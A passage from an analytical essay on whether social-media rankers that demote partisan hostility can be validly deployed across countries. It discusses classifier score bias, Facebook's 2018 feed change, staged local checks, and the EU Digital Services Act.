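In a second country, posts are exactly as hostile, but the model scores each one two points higher, perhaps because it classifies bluntness as anger. The mean score there is 13, only half a standard deviation below the cut-off, so the platform demotes 309 of every 1,000 posts instead of 67. An engineer who looked only at the scores might conclude that the second country needed the ranker most.

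Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran it on German tweets about Covid vaccines and on English translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A platform that moderated posts automatically by these scores would, on average, have acted against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English.

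Translation is unlikely to explain the German gap. Machine translation can soften an insult, which would lower the English scores, but translating Italian tweets into English barely changed their scores. Umlauts weren't the cause either. A handful of exact values made up more than 10 percent of the German scores, which suggests a fault inside the model. These results show that a widely used tool could have a large error in a major European language. But the scores date from 2022 and 2023 and concern toxicity, so they don't show how a current language model would rate partisan animosity.

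A company can also move the cut-off, and lowering it by two points has the same effect as adding two points to every score. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Instagram reported a surge of violent content in the region, and Meta lowered its threshold for acting on offensive content from 80 to 40 percent, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that Meta limited the change to this conflict and meant it to be temporary, but had not reversed it by 11 December. Quartz reports that in one case the board reviewed, software removed a post and rejected the user's appeal with no human involved.

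### When the order is enough

An error that shifts every score by the same amount does no harm if the platform only sorts posts from one country, because their order stays the same. Three posts that should score 10, 13 and 15 would score 12, 15 and 17 in the second country, and the most hostile would still come last. But if the platform demoted every post scoring above 14, it would demote two of them instead of one. The system that Jia and colleagues built sorts the whole feed, so such an error would not change the order of posts. The one that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X moves a post only if it gets at least four yes answers, so the error might change which posts it moves.

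Sorting stops being safe when a feed mixes languages. A reader in Brussels might follow people writing in French and in Dutch. If the model scores French posts two points too high, a French post that should score 13 gets 15 and appears below a more hostile Dutch post correctly scored 14. The reader then sees less from French speakers.

A real platform would probably combine hostility with its existing predictions, for example like this:

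*rank score = predicted engagement − weight × hostility*

If every post's hostility score is two points too high, every post's ranking score falls by the same amount and the order stays the same. But if the system scores only political posts, the error pushes them all down relative to other posts. If the scores in one country are twice as spread out, hostility affects the ranking twice as much there. A combined ranking therefore needs scores with comparable spacing, much as metric invariance requires equal loadings. A shared cut-off or a mixed-language feed also needs scores with a comparable starting point, as scalar invariance does.

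A platform could avoid the shared cut-off by demoting the most hostile 6.7 percent of posts in each country. This would correct an error that shifts all of a country's scores equally, but it assumes that every country has the same share of hostile posts. For example, the platform would demote the same share of posts in Norway as in a country close to civil war.

### Failures that better calibration would not fix

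Even a well-calibrated ranker could treat criticism of a government as partisan animosity. For example, someone might post, "Party thugs beat my brother outside the polling station. Only a coward still votes for them." The post reports an attack on a voter, but it also contains name-calling and strong emotion, so the prompts would give it a high score. Where one party has governed for decades, almost any angry complaint about the police or the hospitals is also an attack on that party. Demoting both sides' insults at the same rate could still hurt the opposition more if the government controls television.

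This failure is only inferred from how the prompts work, but moderation systems offer some related evidence. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and accused Meta of suppressing support for Palestinians. Human Rights Watch says the cases may not be representative, so they can't show how common the problem was. Quartz reports that Meta's filter was poor at distinguishing posts that supported Hamas from posts that discussed or condemned it. A hostility ranker could similarly mistake posts that report abuse for abusive posts.

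A ranker can also protect the wrong group, or protect one group better than another. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights advocacy group and a party to the dispute, says Meta acknowledged in internal documents that its classifiers for hostile speech in Hebrew were weak. A weak Hebrew classifier would leave Arabic speakers with less protection from Hebrew abuse. This example comes from moderation, and it is an inference that a polarization ranker would protect party supporters while missing attacks on ethnic groups. The inference is plausible for Kenya, where annotators labelled most of the polarized election posts as ethnic.

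The third danger is that scores fall while hostility stays the same. Nogara and colleagues cite research on German Telegram messages in which replacing words with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered Perspective's toxicity scores. If people started using nicknames that the model didn't know in half of a country's hostile posts, the platform would record a 50 percent improvement, but readers who knew the nicknames would see no difference. Researchers have observed this weakness in a toxicity classifier, but not yet in a ranker built to reduce polarization. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge more generally that there is always a gap between a value and the measure that stands in for it, and that an optimizing system can exploit the gap.

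### Feeds already have a goal

Defenders of these rankers can reply that platforms already optimize feeds worldwide for engagement without first checking the political effects in each country. Bernstein and colleagues argue that every feed algorithm contains some idea of what good content is, so designers can't avoid the choice by doing nothing. Requiring local experts to approve a ranker that lowers hostility, but not one that optimizes engagement, may keep the more harmful feed in place.

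This is a strong argument for comparing a new ranker with the current feed rather than with a perfect one, but it doesn't show which is better in Poland or India. Facebook's best-known attempt to improve its feed is a useful precedent because it was also well-intentioned and applied across countries.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on leaked documents, reports that Facebook also made the change because people were commenting and posting less. Under the internal point system, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers for how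 closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 10 likes and five significant comments, even if all were furious, earned 160 points, compared with 100 for a post with 100 likes and no comments.

The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse, even though a metric meant to represent their experience had improved.

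In April 2019, Facebook researchers who had travelled around the European Union reported complaints from political parties about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half positive and half negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The same document, quoted in a *Washington Post* report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), records that mainstream parties in several countries complained of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics".

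Facebook rejected the broader accusation. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who noted that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson argued that if Facebook were the main cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and it isn't. That is a fair point about the main cause, but the parties had a narrower complaint, about the kind of post the new formula rewarded.

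The parties have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own insults, and an outside analysis only partly supports them. The Polish analytics firm Sotrender found that after 2018 the major parties' negative posts were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mix of posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Sotrender studied only official pages, and parties make many of their attacks elsewhere.

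Facebook took years to respond. In spring 2020, it reduced the weight of predicted reshares for civic and health posts. Staff proposed extending this change, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to do so if it would reduce interactions. By October 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 to 0.

This history partly supports the defenders, because an engagement formula may well have made politics nastier in countries where nobody had tested for this effect. But it also shows how a new ranker could fail. Facebook replaced a reasonable aim with a count of comments and reshares, and some parties apparently adapted to the count. A count of hostile posts could mislead in the same way, so the case for local checks applies to both kinds of ranker.

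### Five checks, in order

Before introducing a hostility ranker in a new country, a team could start with the checks that need the fewest resources and stop if one revealed a serious problem.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local experts ask whether the construct applies | The wrong out-group, variables that don't apply or that reverse | Blind spots the experts share, or things they are afraid to say |
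| 2. Invariance test on survey answers | Questions that work differently from the rest | A bias in every question, and any error in scoring posts |
| 3. Local raters test the classifier | Shifted scores, unknown slang, criticism mistaken for hostility | Whether demoting posts changes anyone's feelings |
| 4. Small local trial | A large effect in the wrong direction | Small effects, and changes in what parties choose to post |
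| 5. Monitoring after launch | Unequal treatment of groups, slow changes, adaptation | Harms that nobody thought to measure |

The experts should come from several political sides and see the actual prompts alongside real local posts. Each could then try to write a post that a decent citizen might publish but the ranker would demote. If such posts are easy to write for one side but not for another, the construct needs changing before anyone pays for a survey.

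The survey test matters most if the company wants to compare countries or reuse one questionnaire everywhere. If the test failed, the company couldn't validly rank countries by hostility, but it could still run a trial within one country.

In the third check, the team should compare average scores as well as correlations. In the cut-off example, local raters using the same standard as the original raters would give a mean of 11, while the model gives 13, and the team could correct the difference. Having both groups rate the same translated posts would help to show whether they use the same standard. The team should also calculate errors separately for posts about the government, the opposition and minorities, because a low overall error can hide a high error for one of them.

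A small trial can detect a large harm more reliably than a small benefit. In the X experiment, the confidence interval for the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts extended about two degrees either side of the estimate, and with a quarter as many people it would extend about four. A trial of that size would usually miss a two-degree improvement but would probably detect a six-degree harm. It would still be useful, because researchers can be wrong about the direction of an effect. They expected leaving Facebook to make Bosnians warmer toward other ethnic groups, but it made them colder.

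The trial should also measure more than the attitude the ranker targets. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes before their experiment began, and three changed significantly: polarization, positive experiences and active time on the platforms. If they had measured only polarization, they wouldn't have learned that users' experiences got slightly worse.

A trial with a few hundred readers can't show how politicians will write once everyone has the new feed. Facebook's change seems to have done its damage by altering how they wrote, so a platform has to keep monitoring after launch. Bernstein and colleagues recommend regular monitoring with surveys, records of behaviour and models. A platform could leave a small random group of users on the old ranking for comparison, publish how often it demotes posts by each party's supporters, and interview parties and journalists, as Facebook's researchers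 did. Facebook's staff found many of the problems but didn't have the power to act on them, so a platform should also decide in advance what result would make it switch the ranker off.

### Alternatives to one worldwide construct

A platform could let each country choose its own construct. Bosnians might target hostility between ethnic groups, and Chileans might target hostility between the camps in a referendum. This would fit local politics better, but the platform could no longer compare results between countries, and whoever chose the construct would gain considerable power. The choice would also need regular review, because camps like those in Chile can change within months.

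Bridging systems avoid naming a construct. They could require agreement across more than one divide, including the one along the second axis in Community Notes ratings. This stricter rule would be hardest to meet in languages with few raters.

Another option is to give users more control. The European Parliament notes that under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer a recommendation option that isn't based on profiling. A choice of feeds lets users avoid a ranker that works poorly in their country. It does less for the targets of abuse, because the people who most enjoy hostile posts can choose to keep seeing them. Many users also never change the default, so the company would still choose for them.

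Developers can also collect preferences from several countries before they build anything. The largest open data set of this kind is Community Alignment, which Meta researchers describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). For it, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers, two thirds of them in languages other than English.

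The researchers first surveyed about 15,000 people in the same countries. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose one of four answers, three of which the researchers had written or selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security. Only 41 percent of participants' scores fell within the range of the models' scores.

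Offering people a choice of model answers can't reveal a preference that none of the answers reflects. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a religious user who is struggling with a loss. If the model offers four secular replies, the user can't show that they would have preferred comfort from their faith. The researchers therefore asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of requests with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 percent to 60 percent on average.

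The same lesson applies to feeds. If a company asks Indians to choose between four rankers that all target partisan animosity, it won't find out that they care more about hostility between religions. But Community Alignment covers chatbots rather than posts, and its five countries all hold competitive elections. Its value dimensions also come from the World Values Survey, and researchers dispute whether that survey's results are comparable across countries. Knowing which feed people prefer also doesn't show how that feed affects their opinion of their neighbours.

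### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act is the clearest existing law that could make a platform carry out some of these checks. It covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Council of the European Union, 2022). Under Article 34, they must assess the risks their services create there, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must do so every year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider their recommender systems and "specific regional or linguistic aspects". A company that wanted to launch a hostility ranker across the EU would therefore probably have to assess it first.

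Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one such measure. Platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language in which they use it. These reports would help expose an error like the one in German, but the duty may not cover a ranker that demotes lawful posts that break no platform rules.

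None of this obliges a platform to reduce polarization. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, writes that the civic discourse category is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial. It adds that tolerating opposing views is part of civic discourse, so platforms need to take particular care over freedom of expression. Some civil society groups told the board that limiting the visibility of political content can itself put civic discourse at risk. A ranker that demotes angry political posts could therefore count as a remedy, a risk or both.

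Under the law's preamble, platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected, which resembles the first and third checks. But the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD found that the platforms' first reports often treated civic discourse superficially, concentrated on elections and largely overlooked polarization and the hidden demotion of political posts.

Regulators have begun to apply these articles to ranking systems. In November 2026, the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk of repeatedly showing people videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The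 finding is preliminary and doesn't concern politics, but it could affect other large platforms with similar feeds.

The Act covers only risks within the EU, so a platform could comply with it by testing its ranker carefully in Greek and not at all in Amharic.

### When the government is one of the sides

Falkenberg and colleagues write that decisions about reducing polarization "must rest with local stakeholders and decision makers". This rule is sensible for Belgium but harder to follow in a country where the most important decision makers lead one of the hostile camps. A government that chose the definition of partisan animosity could have the platform demote its critics and call the result social peace.

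Leaving the decision to the company is also a problem, because nobody in the country elected it and it may want to keep the government's goodwill. Treating all legal parties equally works only where the government can't ban its rivals. In a discussion quoted by the *Washington Post*, a Facebook employee made the case for equal treatment, objecting to judging some European parties as less worthy of distribution, since "all the parties in the analysis are legal".

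Dividing the decision would be safer. Local people from the governing side, the opposition, minorities and the press could each propose what the ranker should target and object to particular rules. Raters from all these groups could test it, and an independent body outside the country could publish the results and block the launch. The government would take part, but it wouldn't choose the raters or know who they were. Members of the opposition may still be too frightened to take part honestly, or may live in exile and have lost touch with events at home.

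If no independent local people can take part safely, a platform has little basis for deciding which political hostility to demote, and it shouldn't try. It could still make changes that don't require judging who is hostile to whom. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already reducing the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before staff proposed doing so more widely. Even that change can favour one side, because an opposition without access to television may depend on reshares to reach people.
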